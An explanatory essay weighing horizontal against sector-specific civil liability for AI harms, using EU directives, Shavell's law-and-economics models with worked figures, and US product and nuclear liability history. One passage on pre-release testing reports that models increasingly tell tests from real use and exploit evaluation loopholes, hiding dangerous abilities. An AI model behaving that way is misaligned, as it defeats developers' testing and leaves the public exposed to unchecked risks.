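# Should liability for harms from advanced AI be horizontal or sector specific?

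## What makes an AI liability regime horizontal or sector specific?

Civil liability law determines when one party must pay for harm to another. This question arises with AI when, for example, a driverless car hits a cyclist or a medical program recommends the wrong drug. Legislators can create a horizontal regime, which applies the same liability rules across industries, or a sector-specific regime, which gives one industry or use, such as vaccines or driverless cars, its own rules.

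The choice between horizontal and sector-specific liability would matter less if each AI system stayed in one industry, as older systems mostly did. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a narrow model might steer a car or diagnose a disease, but the same model will not do both. A general-purpose model can do many tasks in many industries, so a hospital and a bank may both use software that contains it. Sector rules then treat the same model in several different ways, while a horizontal rule treats very different uses alike.

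### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a hospital patient receives ten times the right dose of a drug because the doctor followed the advice of a dosing program. A software firm built the program on a general-purpose model trained by another company, the developer. The software firm and the hospital are both deployers, since the firm put the model to use in a product and the hospital brought that product onto its wards. The doctor is the user. The patient might sue any of them.

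Whoever the patient sues, the claim requires damage that the law compensates, a failing for which the defendant is legally responsible, and a causal link between the two. Liability regimes differ mainly in what kind of failing they require.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so the court looks at conduct. It asks whether the doctor checked the figure, whether the software firm tried the program on real prescriptions before selling it, and whether the developer knew that its model makes decimal-point errors and told anyone. The patient can bring a negligence claim against the developer without having a contract with it. According to an article in Lawfare, a company owes this duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so the companies building the most advanced models already face liability for careless work that causes physical harm.

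Product liability depends on whether the product was defective rather than on how the company behaved, so a manufacturer that took care is still liable for damage caused by a defect. Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

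Strict product liability is often close to negligence in practice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how "strict" product liability in the United States has drifted back towards negligence for faulty designs and missing warnings. The claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design existed, or that the warning was inadequate. Only manufacturing defects, where an individual item is made incorrectly, still lead to liability without any such inquiry. Software rarely has defects of that sort, since every copy is the same, so most American claims over AI would probably concern design or warnings and resemble negligence claims. European law also softens strict liability. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter written in 2021, Wendehorst observes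 that this defence brings product liability close to liability for fault.

Wendehorst would reserve the term "strict liability" for rules that require proof of little more than causation, and not of a defect. The standard examples are the rules for aircraft, railways, ships and, in many countries, cars. She gives the digital example of a smart garden-watering system that floods a house. The fault may lie in the system, in a humidity sensor bought separately or in another company's weather data, and the owner may never find out which. If the system's operator or producer were strictly liable, the owner would not need to find out, because the water plainly came from the pipes. Most lawyers use the term more loosely, for any liability that requires no proof of carelessness, which includes product liability.

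Negligence and defects are harder to prove with AI because nobody can easily say why a model trained on data gave a particular answer, or trace the answer to a mistake in its development. Wendehorst concludes that negligence is poorly suited to AI harms and that a test of defect may not be fully satisfactory either.

The law must also set how several defendants share liability. It can let a victim recover full damages from any liable company and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves afterwards, as the Product Liability Directive does. It can also divide liability by fault. Colorado did this in 2026 for certain discrimination claims over automated decisions, making developers and deployers each liable according to their relative fault (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026). A third option is channelling, a rule that directs every claim to one named party. Bertolini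 (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, prefers a single defendant for high-risk AI, arguing that victims should not have to work out who did what in a supply chain.

### How wide is "horizontal"?

The vocabulary comes from debates about regulation. Park (2024), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, traces "horizontal" to the memorandum that accompanied the EU's AI Act and the rival term, "context-specific", to British policy papers. Other writers have used "omnibus" and "sectoral" for much the same distinction. But a country's choice about regulation does not determine its choice about liability. "Horizontal" is also ambiguous, since it can mean covering all AI, all software or all products.

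The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a proposal on fault-based claims that the Commission has since withdrawn, was horizontal across all AI. The Product Liability Directive is horizontal across all products, covering all movable goods and now explicitly including software. A rule for all software would fall between the two in scope. It would apply equally to a payroll program and a language model, but not to a car's brakes.

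Rules of these different widths lead to different disputes about what they cover. An all-AI rule needs a definition of AI, and Bertolini remarks that the AI Act's definition is broad enough to include a smart toothbrush. An all-products rule needs a definition of a product instead. The EU's version excludes services as such and mere information, so parties may dispute whether it covers harm caused by something a program told its user.

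Bertolini classes both European directives as horizontal and objects to them for that reason. He argues that legislators have given medicine, road traffic and finance different liability rules because they want different behaviour in each, and that as AI spreads into every field, a uniform AI rule would erase those differences without anyone having decided to. He would rather write rules for one class of application at a time and eventually absorb them into the ordinary law of medicine or traffic. He admits that this would require more legislation, which would take longer to arrive.

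The Commission also argued for its 2022 proposal on the grounds that companies would otherwise face 27 diverging national regimes. This supports European rules more strongly than horizontal ones, since a Europe-wide law on driverless cars alone would also spare carmakers the 27 regimes. Ramakrishnan gives a better reason for horizontal rules. He defends negligence as the main basis for claims against the developers of general-purpose models because it is the most general tool in tort law (the law of civil wrongs), and these models change function too readily for a narrower one.

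Actual legal systems mix the two designs. The European Union's Product Liability Directive does not apply to nuclear accidents covered by international conventions, and it preserves the special compensation systems that some member states already had for medicines. A law that applies to all sectors can also be used mainly in a few. Bertolini notes that most litigation under the directive's 1985 predecessor was concentrated in four fields, because people sue only where a claim is worth its cost.

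### A separate choice from negligence or strict liability

How widely a liability rule applies is a separate decision from what the claimant must prove. A horizontal regime can therefore require proof of fault, and sector rules do not necessarily protect the industry they cover. Existing laws and proposals include both strict and fault-based rules of each kind.

| | Claimant must prove a lack of care | Claimant need not prove a lack of care |
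|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | AI Liability Directive (proposed 2022, withdrawn 2025) | Product Liability Directive (2024) |
| Sector specific | Medical malpractice | Nuclear liability |

Nuclear liability is the clearest example of strict liability, since the operator of a plant pays for an accident whether or not anyone was careless. The Product Liability Directive is a less clear example, because claimants must still prove a defect. Medical malpractice law is also a debatable example of a sector-specific regime, since in many countries it is general negligence law applied to doctors, whose conduct is compared with that of competent colleagues. It counts as sector specific because courts and legislatures have given it standards that they do not apply to, say, drivers.

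The European debate is easier to follow when a law's scope is kept separate from its standard of liability. Bertolini criticized the AI Liability Directive partly because it covered every kind of fault-based claim and partly because it relied on fault at all. Someone could accept either criticism and reject the other. If a horizontal law works badly, it may have the wrong scope, or it may have the right scope and the wrong standard.

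### Rules triggered by capability

A third design bases liability on what the model can do, regardless of industry. Under this capability-based regime, a simple dosing calculator would stay under ordinary law, while a powerful general-purpose model would carry heavier liability wherever it was used. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposed something close to this, strict liability for general-purpose AI systems. Ramakrishnan cites the legal scholar Gabriel Weil for the similar idea that courts might hold such models to a stricter standard than narrow ones. Both use generality as the trigger for stricter liability, but it is a rough proxy for danger, because a narrow model trained to design toxins could be more dangerous than a mediocre chatbot.

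The European category of "high-risk" AI depends mostly on how a system is used rather than on its capabilities. In 2020 the European Parliament drafted a regulation with strict liability for systems on a high-risk list and presumed fault for all other AI. The AI Act's later high-risk category includes systems used in hiring and medical devices. Liability built on such a list is a hybrid because it attaches a schedule of uses to one horizontal law. Bertolini accepts this hybrid as a workable compromise but doubts that everything on the AI Act's list is equally dangerous.

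### Before the harm and after it

Regulation sets requirements for companies before anyone is hurt, while liability applies after harm has occurred. A regulator can block a release before there is a victim, but only if it has foreseen the hazard. A court doesn't need to have foreseen the hazard, but it must wait for someone to bring a claim. The European Commission called safety rules and liability "two sides of the same coin". Breaking a safety rule can help a claimant prove the case, and meeting one can protect a company where the law provides a compliance defence, also known as a safe harbour. Ramakrishnan describes present regulation of the most advanced models as "anemic" and expects tort law to be the main way of governing them until that changes.

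Alignment and testing before release are two kinds of precaution that matter particularly for advanced AI. Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend. In the dosing case, it might include training the model to express uncertainty instead of producing a confident number. Testing before release means checking the model for dangerous abilities and failures, for example by running it on thousands of old prescriptions whose right answers are known.

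Testing has recently become harder to trust. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release. This is a particular problem for negligence, because a developer whose model passes every customary test may be able to show a court that it was careful even if the model was not safe.

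### Five tests for comparing the designs

A liability rule can compensate victims well and still do little to make models safer, or the reverse. Five tests bring out the differences.

1. Which harms does the rule cover? Wendehorst separates physical harm from violations of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, and from purely economic loss. The Product Liability Directive pays for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. Discrimination or a purely financial loss does not by itself give rise to a claim under it.

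2. How much of the cost reaches the developer? If only the hospital pays for the overdose, the company that trained the model notices only when the hospital or the software firm can recover the money from it, or takes its business elsewhere.

3. Can courts see the precautions that matter? A judge can ask whether a doctor read the chart. Judging whether a developer did enough alignment work is much harder, and the main evidence is in the developer's own files. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of being sued may discourage developers from investigating risks, or from disclosing what they find.

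4. Can the defendant pay? A company is judgment-proof if the damages would exceed what it has, and the part it could never pay gives it no reason to take care. The European Parliament's 2020 draft required operators of high-risk AI to carry insurance, but it also capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million for a single operation of a system, however many people were hurt.

5. What does the rule cost useful products? In a 2020 survey that the Commission cites, 43% of European companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an obstacle, which put it ahead of every other external one. Ramakrishnan's worry concerns developers. Much of the good a general-purpose model does goes to people who never pay its maker, so a developer that must pay for all of the harm may hold back a model that would have left the public better off.

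## How does liability change what a developer spends on safety?

Economists treat liability as a price on accidents. A developer that must pay for harm has a reason to spend on prevention as long as each extra dollar saves more than a dollar in expected damages. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) set out the standard model, comparing how the two rules affect how carefully people do something and how much of it they do.

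### How much care to take

Suppose a developer spends x on care, which for an AI company could mean alignment research, testing before release or monitoring afterwards. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm H, so the expected harm is p(x)H. Society does best when the total cost, x + p(x)H, is as low as possible. That total is rarely lowest at zero risk, because preventing the last few accidents usually costs more than the harm they would cause.

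In this example, a developer's model could cause an accident costing $1 billion. The chance of the accident is 5% if the developer spends nothing on care, 3% if it spends $10 million, 1.5% if it spends $20 million and 1% if it spends $30 million. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence ($20 million standard) | Developer's cost, strict liability, only $400 million in assets |
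|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 10 | 3% | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 22 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 15 | 35 | 35 | 20 | 26 |
| 30 | 1% | 10 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 34 |

The best amount of safety spending for society is $20 million. The first $10 million cuts expected harm by $20 million and the second cuts it by $15 million, so both are worth spending. A third $10 million would cut it by only $5 million.

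Under strict liability, the developer pays for both its care and any harm, so its costs equal society's and it spends $20 million on care. Under negligence, a court that calculates correctly will require $20 million of care, and a developer that spends this much owes nothing even if the accident happens. Spending only $10 million would save it $10 million but expose it to $30 million in expected damages. Spending $30 million would gain it nothing, so it chooses $20 million under this rule too. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) credits Brown (1973) with the first proof of this result.

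If the developer spends $20 million on care, $15 million of expected harm remains. Under strict liability the developer pays for that harm, while under negligence the victims bear it because the developer was not careless.

Under strict liability a court also has less to work out, because it has to measure only the harm. Under negligence it must also find out what care the developer took and decide what care it should have taken. This matters for the choice between horizontal and sector-specific regimes because the right amount of care differs greatly between a hospital dosing program and one that recommends films. Under a horizontal strict liability rule nobody has to work out either amount, since the damages in each industry already reflect the harm done there. A horizontal negligence rule leaves judges to find the right standard for each use, case by case. Legislators who write sector-specific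 rules can set those standards for judges, if they know enough about the sector.

### How widely to deploy

A developer also decides how many deployments of its model to sell, which Shavell calls the level of activity. If z is the number of deployments and b(z) is the benefit from them, the best z for society maximises b(z) − z(x + p(x)H). A strictly liable developer maximises the same expression. Under negligence, the developer takes the required care and expects to pay no damages, so it maximises b(z) − zx and ignores the harm from the remaining accidents.

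Suppose the figures in the table apply separately to each industry where the developer offers its model, so that care costs $20 million and leaves $15 million of expected harm. The developer will enter any industry that earns it more than $20 million under negligence, but only those that earn it more than $35 million under strict liability. If offering the model in an industry creates $25 million of benefit, all of which goes to the developer, it will enter under negligence even though society loses $10 million overall.

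Shavell illustrates the point with taxis. Careful taxi drivers still hit some pedestrians, but under a negligence rule they don't pay for the harm. Competition then keeps fares below the full cost of a ride, passengers take too many rides, and more pedestrians get hurt. Strict liability would add the expected cost of these accidents to the fare.

Courts seldom treat excessive deployment as carelessness, though in principle they could. Weil observes in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. He expects them to be equally narrow with AI, asking whether a developer used well-established alignment techniques and not whether it should have built that kind of system, given how little anyone knew about aligning it. Shavell identifies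 a partial remedy, which is for courts to demand more care than would otherwise be worthwhile. This would make the activity more expensive and so discourage some of it.

Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) rejects the requirement that the activity be uncommon. That requirement would suit AI poorly. Strict liability would make a developer consider how widely to deploy a general-purpose model, but wide deployment makes the model more common and so could exempt it from strict liability.

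The argument for strict liability is weaker when the victims are customers. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, diners who know the risk take it into account when deciding whether to eat out, so they eat out the right amount even under a negligence rule. Diners who underestimate the risk eat out too often, and strict liability corrects this by raising meal prices to reflect the risk. If restaurants had no liability, diners who knew only the average risk could not reward cleaner restaurants because they could not tell which ones were cleaner. Companies choosing between AI models may be in a similar position, since they cannot easily check which is safer. People who never chose the model, such as a cyclist hit by a driverless car, have no influence as customers, and Weil makes them central to his argument for liability.

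Strict liability can also reduce activity too much. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, share Ramakrishnan's worry about benefits that the developer never collects. Suppose the industry worth $25 million to the developer is worth another $20 million to people who never pay it. Society would gain $10 million from the deployment ($45 million in benefits minus the full cost of $35 million), but a strictly liable developer would stay out. Buiten and colleagues suggest that strict liability strengthens the case for public support of innovation. A subsidy could make up for the uncollected benefit while preserving the developer's incentive to take care, which a lighter liability rule would weaken.

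### Developers that cannot pay, and harms nobody sues over

The last column of the table shows a developer with $400 million in assets. It cannot lose more than it has, so a 5% chance of the accident costs it $20 million in expectation, not $50 million. Spending $10 million on care would save it only $8 million, so it spends nothing, which is known as the judgment-proof effect. The developer would need more than $500 million in assets for the first $10 million of care to be worthwhile, and about $667 million for the second.

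A developer may also escape paying because nobody sues. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, combines the two problems in one formula. If A is the firm's assets and q is the chance that someone sues after an accident, the firm minimises x + p(x) × q × min(H, A), where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. A company that could pay for the whole harm but has only a 40% chance of being sued therefore behaves like the company with $400 million, and spends nothing on safety. The same is true of a company that pays 40% of each award while a deployer pays the rest.

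According to Shavell, victims may not sue because they cannot trace the harm to its source, because it appears only years later, or because it is spread so thinly that no one person finds a claim worthwhile. Harm is usually easy to trace when a driverless car hits a cyclist, since there is a damaged car and an identifiable maker. When a model gives thousands of people slightly worse medical advice, there is no such evidence, and most of them will never learn that the advice was the problem.

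Negligence gives a developer with limited assets more reason to take care than strict liability does. If the court requires $20 million of care, a developer with $400 million in assets can spend that sum and owe nothing, or spend nothing and expect to pay $20 million in damages. That developer is indifferent between the two, and any richer developer would take the care. Under strict liability, a developer would need $667 million in assets to reach the same point, because care only makes damages less likely, whereas under negligence the required care removes liability entirely. Negligence may therefore produce more safety than strict liability for a start-up whose precautions a court can easily check.

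### Care that courts cannot measure

That advantage disappears when the court cannot observe the precautions. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court cannot know this, so it cannot make mirror-checking part of the standard, and a driver gains nothing under negligence by doing it. A strictly liable driver does gain, because having fewer accidents means paying less in damages.

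Suppose that the first $10 million in the example buys documented tests, and the second buys alignment research that no outsider can evaluate. The court can require only the tests. Under negligence, the developer stops at $10 million, and the chance of an accident stays at 3%. Under strict liability, it spends the full $20 million without anyone having to check its research. This is a good reason to prefer strict liability for developers of advanced AI, provided they can pay. This assumes that the developer can tell which research reduces the risk. If it can't, strict liability gives it a reason to find out but doesn't help it decide where to spend the money.

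Uncertainty about the standard of care can lead a developer to spend too little or too much. A developer may know that $20 million would satisfy any court but think $10 million might be enough. If it puts the chance of a court faulting the lower figure below one in three, it will spend $10 million. If instead it sees a chance above two in three that a court would fault even $20 million, it will spend $30 million to avoid liability. Under strict liability it would spend $20 million in both cases, because no court would have to judge its care.

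Buiten and colleagues describe a version of fault liability that would preserve the right incentive by charging a company only for the extra risk its carelessness created. If the best achievable chance of failure was 1%, the actual chance was 5%, and the failure caused €1 million of harm, the company would pay €800,000, because carelessness accounts for four-fifths of the risk. The company has the same incentive to take care as under strict liability but pays less in total, which matters if policymakers want companies to enter the market. In the $1 billion example, a developer that had spent nothing on safety would owe $700 million after an accident. However, the court must know both probabilities to calculate what a company owes.

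A court can judge whether a firm was careful more easily for some kinds of accident than for others. A firm that sells thousands of drones will see a steady number of separate crashes, and a court can compare its record with what a careful firm would achieve. When a failure is rare and harms many people at once, the court has only one event to look at and cannot tell whether its probability was 1% or 5%. Buiten and colleagues conclude that strict liability is the more practical rule for these failures. Their example is an AI system that fails to stop a theft of personal data. A flaw in a general-purpose model would also qualify, because every product built on the model could fail in the same way.

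### Victims who can take care too

The analysis so far assumes that only the developer can prevent the accident. When victims can also help, unqualified strict liability gives them no reason to, since the developer pays for all the harm. The usual solution is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing. Shavell shows that this defence leads both sides to take the right amount of care if the court sets the standard for victims correctly. But the court then has to judge the victim's conduct, and avoiding such judgments was one of strict liability's advantages.

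No liability rule can get everyone's level of activity right as well. Drivers and pedestrians would each have to bear the full cost of an accident to drive or walk the right number of miles, but the full cost cannot fall on both. Shavell therefore concludes that the law should put the cost on the side whose activity it is more important to limit.

This favours strict liability towards bystanders, who can do little to avoid being hit by a driverless car. The case is less clear for harm to which professional users can contribute. If a dosing program recommends a tenfold overdose, the doctor could check the figure, and the hospital decides how often its staff use the program. Buiten and colleagues expect accidents to depend less on users as AI systems become more autonomous, which would strengthen the case for holding producers liable. The hardest cases involve systems that still need supervision.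 Users may rely on them too much, and it is often unclear when a user should overrule a system meant to make better decisions than they do.

Pricing also affects whether liability discourages use. Shavell notes that when the manufacturer of a power mower is strictly liable, the owner has no reason to mow less often, because the purchase price already included the expected accidents. A flat subscription to an AI model is similar. If the developer instead charges for each use, as a taxi does, it can add a little to each charge for the harm that use is likely to cause.

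### When regulation works better than liability

Several of these failures of liability don't affect regulation. A regulator can require a precaution whether or not the company could pay for an accident, and whether or not a victim would sue. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four conditions that decide which works better:

- whether companies or regulators know more about the risk
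- whether companies could pay for the harm
- how likely companies are to escape a suit
- how much each system costs to run

Shavell's mathematical model shows how knowledge of risk, ability to pay and the chance of a suit interact. In the model, the harm a firm could cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. Each firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only how the figures are distributed, so it must require the same care from every firm. The best uniform requirement is that each firm spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for the less dangerous firms and too little for the more dangerous ones. Liability lets each firm choose its level of care according to its own risk, but gives it less reason to take care if it has few assets or is unlikely to be sued. When firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, liability alone works better than regulation alone. When they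 have $60,000 and a 50% chance, regulation works better.

Using both liability and regulation often works better than using either alone. In the case with $80,000 in assets, the best requirement falls from $86.12 to $70, because liability already leads most firms to do more than the minimum. A compliance defence would undo this by protecting firms that met the $70 requirement from claims. The more dangerous firms would then have no reason to go beyond it, and the regulator would have to raise the requirement again for everyone. Shavell observes that, as a general legal principle, meeting a regulator's requirements does not protect a company from claims.

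In the model, a uniform requirement does less damage when the firms it covers pose similar risks. A safety requirement for driverless cars is therefore likely to fit its targets better than one for all AI, and liability has its greatest advantage over regulation where uses vary most. This reasoning suggests sector-specific safety standards backed by horizontal liability, unless the capability that makes an AI model dangerous is the same in every sector.

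The knowledge condition mostly favours liability for AI, because developers know their own models far better than officials do. Weil argues that governments' limited expertise is a reason to rely on liability, which gives the companies' own experts an incentive to find the risks. *Law Proofing the Future* reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that a legislature or agency cannot gather enough detailed information. But Shavell also considers risks that a regulator understands better than the firms do. A developer that expects an accident to cost $400 million, when it would cost $1 billion, takes no more care than one with only $400 million to lose. An agency that collected incident reports from every developer might notice such a mistake before the developer did.

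This also limits one of Weil's main arguments. He says that liability works even when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, because damages depend on the harm that actually occurs. Damages do depend on actual harm, but developers decide what to spend on safety beforehand, based on the harm they expect. A developer that thinks catastrophe is impossible will not spend money to avoid paying for one.

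The case for liability is stronger when a developer can pay damages, as large companies can for ordinary accidents. Start-ups may be unable to pay, and some harms are larger than any company's assets, so regulation suits these cases better. Shavell's examples of such harms are hotel fires, collapsing dams and nuclear accidents. Liability also suits AI harms such as car crashes better than diffuse or untraceable harms, for which the developer is more likely to escape suit.

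Liability normally costs less to administer than regulation, because regulators must check even companies that would never have hurt anyone. This advantage is much smaller for the few developers of the most advanced models than for the thousands of businesses that deploy those models.

Most of the conditions therefore support liability for a dosing error or a road accident. For a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, its inability to pay full damages is a strong reason to regulate, but a regulator may have little idea what to require because nobody has seen such an accident. Liability and regulation can then each only partly control the risk, and Shavell's model offers no way around this.

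### When to release

The basic model treats safety as a single purchase, but in practice developers improve a product over years and choose when to start selling it. *Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) models a single company developing driverless cars. At each moment the company decides how much to invest in safety, whether to sell yet and at what price, while buyers can always choose an ordinary car. It must pay a fixed share of the damage from every accident, however careful it was. The paper calibrates the model to the US car market, using 7.4 insurance claims a year for every 100 cars and average damage of about $39,000.

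Making a company bear a larger share of liability makes its self-driving cars safer in the long run but slows their improvement at first. The company launches later and sells fewer cars, so it earns less from early safety improvements. For the first eight years, the cars are safest if the company bears no liability. With a 29% share, the largest compared, the cars take 20 years to become the safest. Above 29%, the company never develops the car.

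Even without liability, the company invests in safety because buyers who bear some of the accident costs will pay less for a dangerous car. In the calibrated model, this incentive is strong enough that society does best when the company's share of liability is zero. The result depends on customers being able to judge how safe the cars are, whereas Shavell's diners could not judge the risk they faced.

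Dawid and Muehlheusser found that a negligence rule leads a maker of driverless cars to invest in safety earlier, but leaves long-run safety no higher than it would be with no liability. The company pays for all the damage until its cars reach a required level of safety and for none of it afterwards, so it hurries to reach that level. The best standard in their calibration allows about 8.5 accidents a year per 100 driverless cars, compared with 7.4 for ordinary ones, because some buyers value the new cars enough to outweigh the extra accidents. Banning sales of cars below a minimum level of safety would produce much the same pattern.

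Dawid and Muehlheusser had no data on what it costs to make driverless cars safer, and they chose values that guaranteed a threshold would exist, so the 29% threshold is not an estimate of how much liability real companies can bear. Empirical studies of other industries have found that liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. Buiten and colleagues argue that liability can also speed up adoption, since people may wait to buy a product if they suspect its maker has too little reason to make it safe.

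The model also fits general-purpose AI less well than cars. The only company in it has no rivals, so it can delay a launch without losing customers. But a developer racing competitors might release early under any of these rules. The negligence version also requires a court to measure exactly how safe the product is, which is much easier for a car with a known accident rate than for an AI system with thousands of uses.

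Delaying a driverless car may also do more harm than delaying a general-purpose model. Buiten and colleagues expect AI generally to be safer than what it replaces, so holding back a good driverless car leaves people with more dangerous human drivers. A new general-purpose model often replaces its own previous version. Delaying it may inconvenience users, but there is less reason to assume that it would leave them in greater danger.

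## Why did some industries get liability rules of their own?

In the United States, liability rules for single industries mostly began as exceptions to general product liability law. Courts developed that law over about a century, while Congress exempted nuclear reactors, vaccines, small aircraft and some medical devices from all or part of it. Britain has more recently added a separate rule for self-driving cars. Each exception addressed a specific problem, and AI raises some of these problems but not others.

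### How product liability became general

A wheel on Donald MacPherson's Buick collapsed, throwing him from the car. He had bought it from a dealer and had no contract with Buick, which argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Judge Cardozo (1916) rejected that argument for New York's highest court. He held that a manufacturer must take care if its product is reasonably certain to endanger people when badly made, and it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again.

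Buick had not made the wheel either. It had bought 80,000 wheels from the same supplier without a known case of bad wood. Cardozo still held Buick responsible, because a reasonable inspection could have found the fault. He left open whether an injured driver could also sue the wheelmaker. In the hospital dosing case, the software firm is in Buick's position and the developer of the underlying model is in the wheelmaker's.

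*A Revisionist History of Products Liability* surveys reported state cases from 1850 to 1916 and finds that courts usually let people sue over careless manufacture even if they had not bought directly from the maker. Textbooks usually date this right to *MacPherson*, but Cardozo's ruling in that case relied on earlier ones about a mislabelled poison, a scaffold and an exploding coffee urn. The ruling didn't settle the matter at once, even in New York. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Van Detta, 2026) finds that the state's intermediate appeal courts hindered the change as often as they helped it.

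The general rule therefore came from many judges applying one idea to new products, without a statute or a list of industries. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that the law on AI should develop in the same way. This method adapts well to new inventions, but the people hurt early on suffer from the uncertainty.

Strict liability followed in 1963. William Greenman was shaping a piece of wood on a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, when the wood flew out and hit his forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had complained too late under the law of sales. Traynor (1963) wrote for California's highest court in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* that the law of sales should not govern the case. A manufacturer is strictly liable if it sells a product knowing that people will use it without checking for defects, and a defect injures someone. Traynor wanted manufacturers to bear the costs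 of such injuries instead of injured people "who are powerless to protect themselves". He listed products that courts had already treated this way, including a skirt, a hair dye, a grinding wheel, a vaccine and an airplane. Makers of vaccines and small airplanes later obtained liability rules of their own.

A year later the Supreme Court of California held, in a case against Ford, that strict liability covers defects "regardless of their source", so a carmaker could not escape liability by blaming a supplier's part. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that publishes influential summaries of American law, included strict liability in section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. The section makes a seller liable for a dangerously defective product even if the seller took "all possible care" and never dealt with the victim (the text is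 reproduced in Cantu's *Reflections on Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts*). According to *Unavoidably Unsafe Products*, a great many states adopted this rule in the 1960s and 1970s, and it influenced Europe's 1985 directive.

The Institute's *Restatement (Third)* of 1998 endorsed the drift back towards negligence for faulty designs by requiring plaintiffs to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A court could compare a badly made item with the maker's own design, but it needed another design to judge the design itself. The plaintiff's experts in *Greenman* had already given the kind of evidence this rule requires when they testified that the Shopsmith's screws were inadequate and that there were better ways to fasten the parts. Some states never adopted the rule and still ask what safety an ordinary consumer would expect.

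Europe adopted a general rule through legislation, a 1985 directive that made producers liable for defective products throughout the European Community. The directive was partly a response to the birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide. It ended a producer's liability ten years after the product went on the market, and it let member states cap the total a producer would owe for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect. Germany kept the separate regime for medicines that it had created in 1976, also in response to thalidomide.

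### Why software stayed outside

Both laws were written with physical objects in mind. The *Restatement (Third)* defines a product mainly as tangible personal property, and the 1985 directive covered movable goods and electricity. Software inside a car counted as part of the car, but it was unclear whether a program sold by itself counted as a product. The European Commission said in 1988 that the directive covered software, but this was not in the text, and lawyers argued about it until the 2024 directive settled the question.

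Courts also hesitated to hold publishers strictly liable for information. In 1991 an American appeals court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product, although two readers had relied on it, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The judges contrasted the book with an aviation chart, which other courts had treated as a product because pilots use it much as they use a compass. They suggested that software that fails to do its job might be more like the chart. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice declined to hold a newspaper strictly liable for a column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom is hard to classify because it resembles both the chart and the book.

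For decades there was little pressure to resolve these doubts. Faulty programs mostly lost people money or data, and tort law generally leaves such losses to contracts. Software companies disclaimed responsibility in their licence terms. Unlike the nuclear industry, the software industry thus escaped most product liability without having to accept licensing or compulsory insurance in return.

### Nuclear power

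Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. Utilities and equipment makers then told Congress they would not take part unless it limited their liability, as Chief Justice Burger recounted in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Congress did so in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

The operator of a nuclear plant must carry insurance. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. Each site has $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With a possible 5% surcharge on those contributions, the two layers provide about $16.3 billion. Operators owe nothing above that amount, and Congress decides whether victims get more. The first layer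 is cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million.

The American version of channelling works through this insurance. Someone hurt in an accident may sue the maker of a faulty pump, but the operator's insurance covers the damages whoever is liable. Brown (2021), writing for a group of energy contractors, argues that this makes claims simpler to process and settle. International nuclear conventions go further and generally allow claims only against the operator. Under either version, a careless supplier may pay nothing toward the victims' compensation, so liability gives it little reason to improve its parts, and the operator has to demand better ones.

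Victims have to prove less after a severe accident. If a release of radiation is what the Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators must waive most of their defences, including that nobody was at fault or that the victim was careless (OpenJurist, *42 U.S.C. § 2210*). Claimants must still show that the accident caused their injury, which is difficult for a cancer that appears twenty years later. Smaller accidents remain under ordinary state law. The regulator decided that even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was not extraordinary, so the waivers did not apply. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for that accident, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

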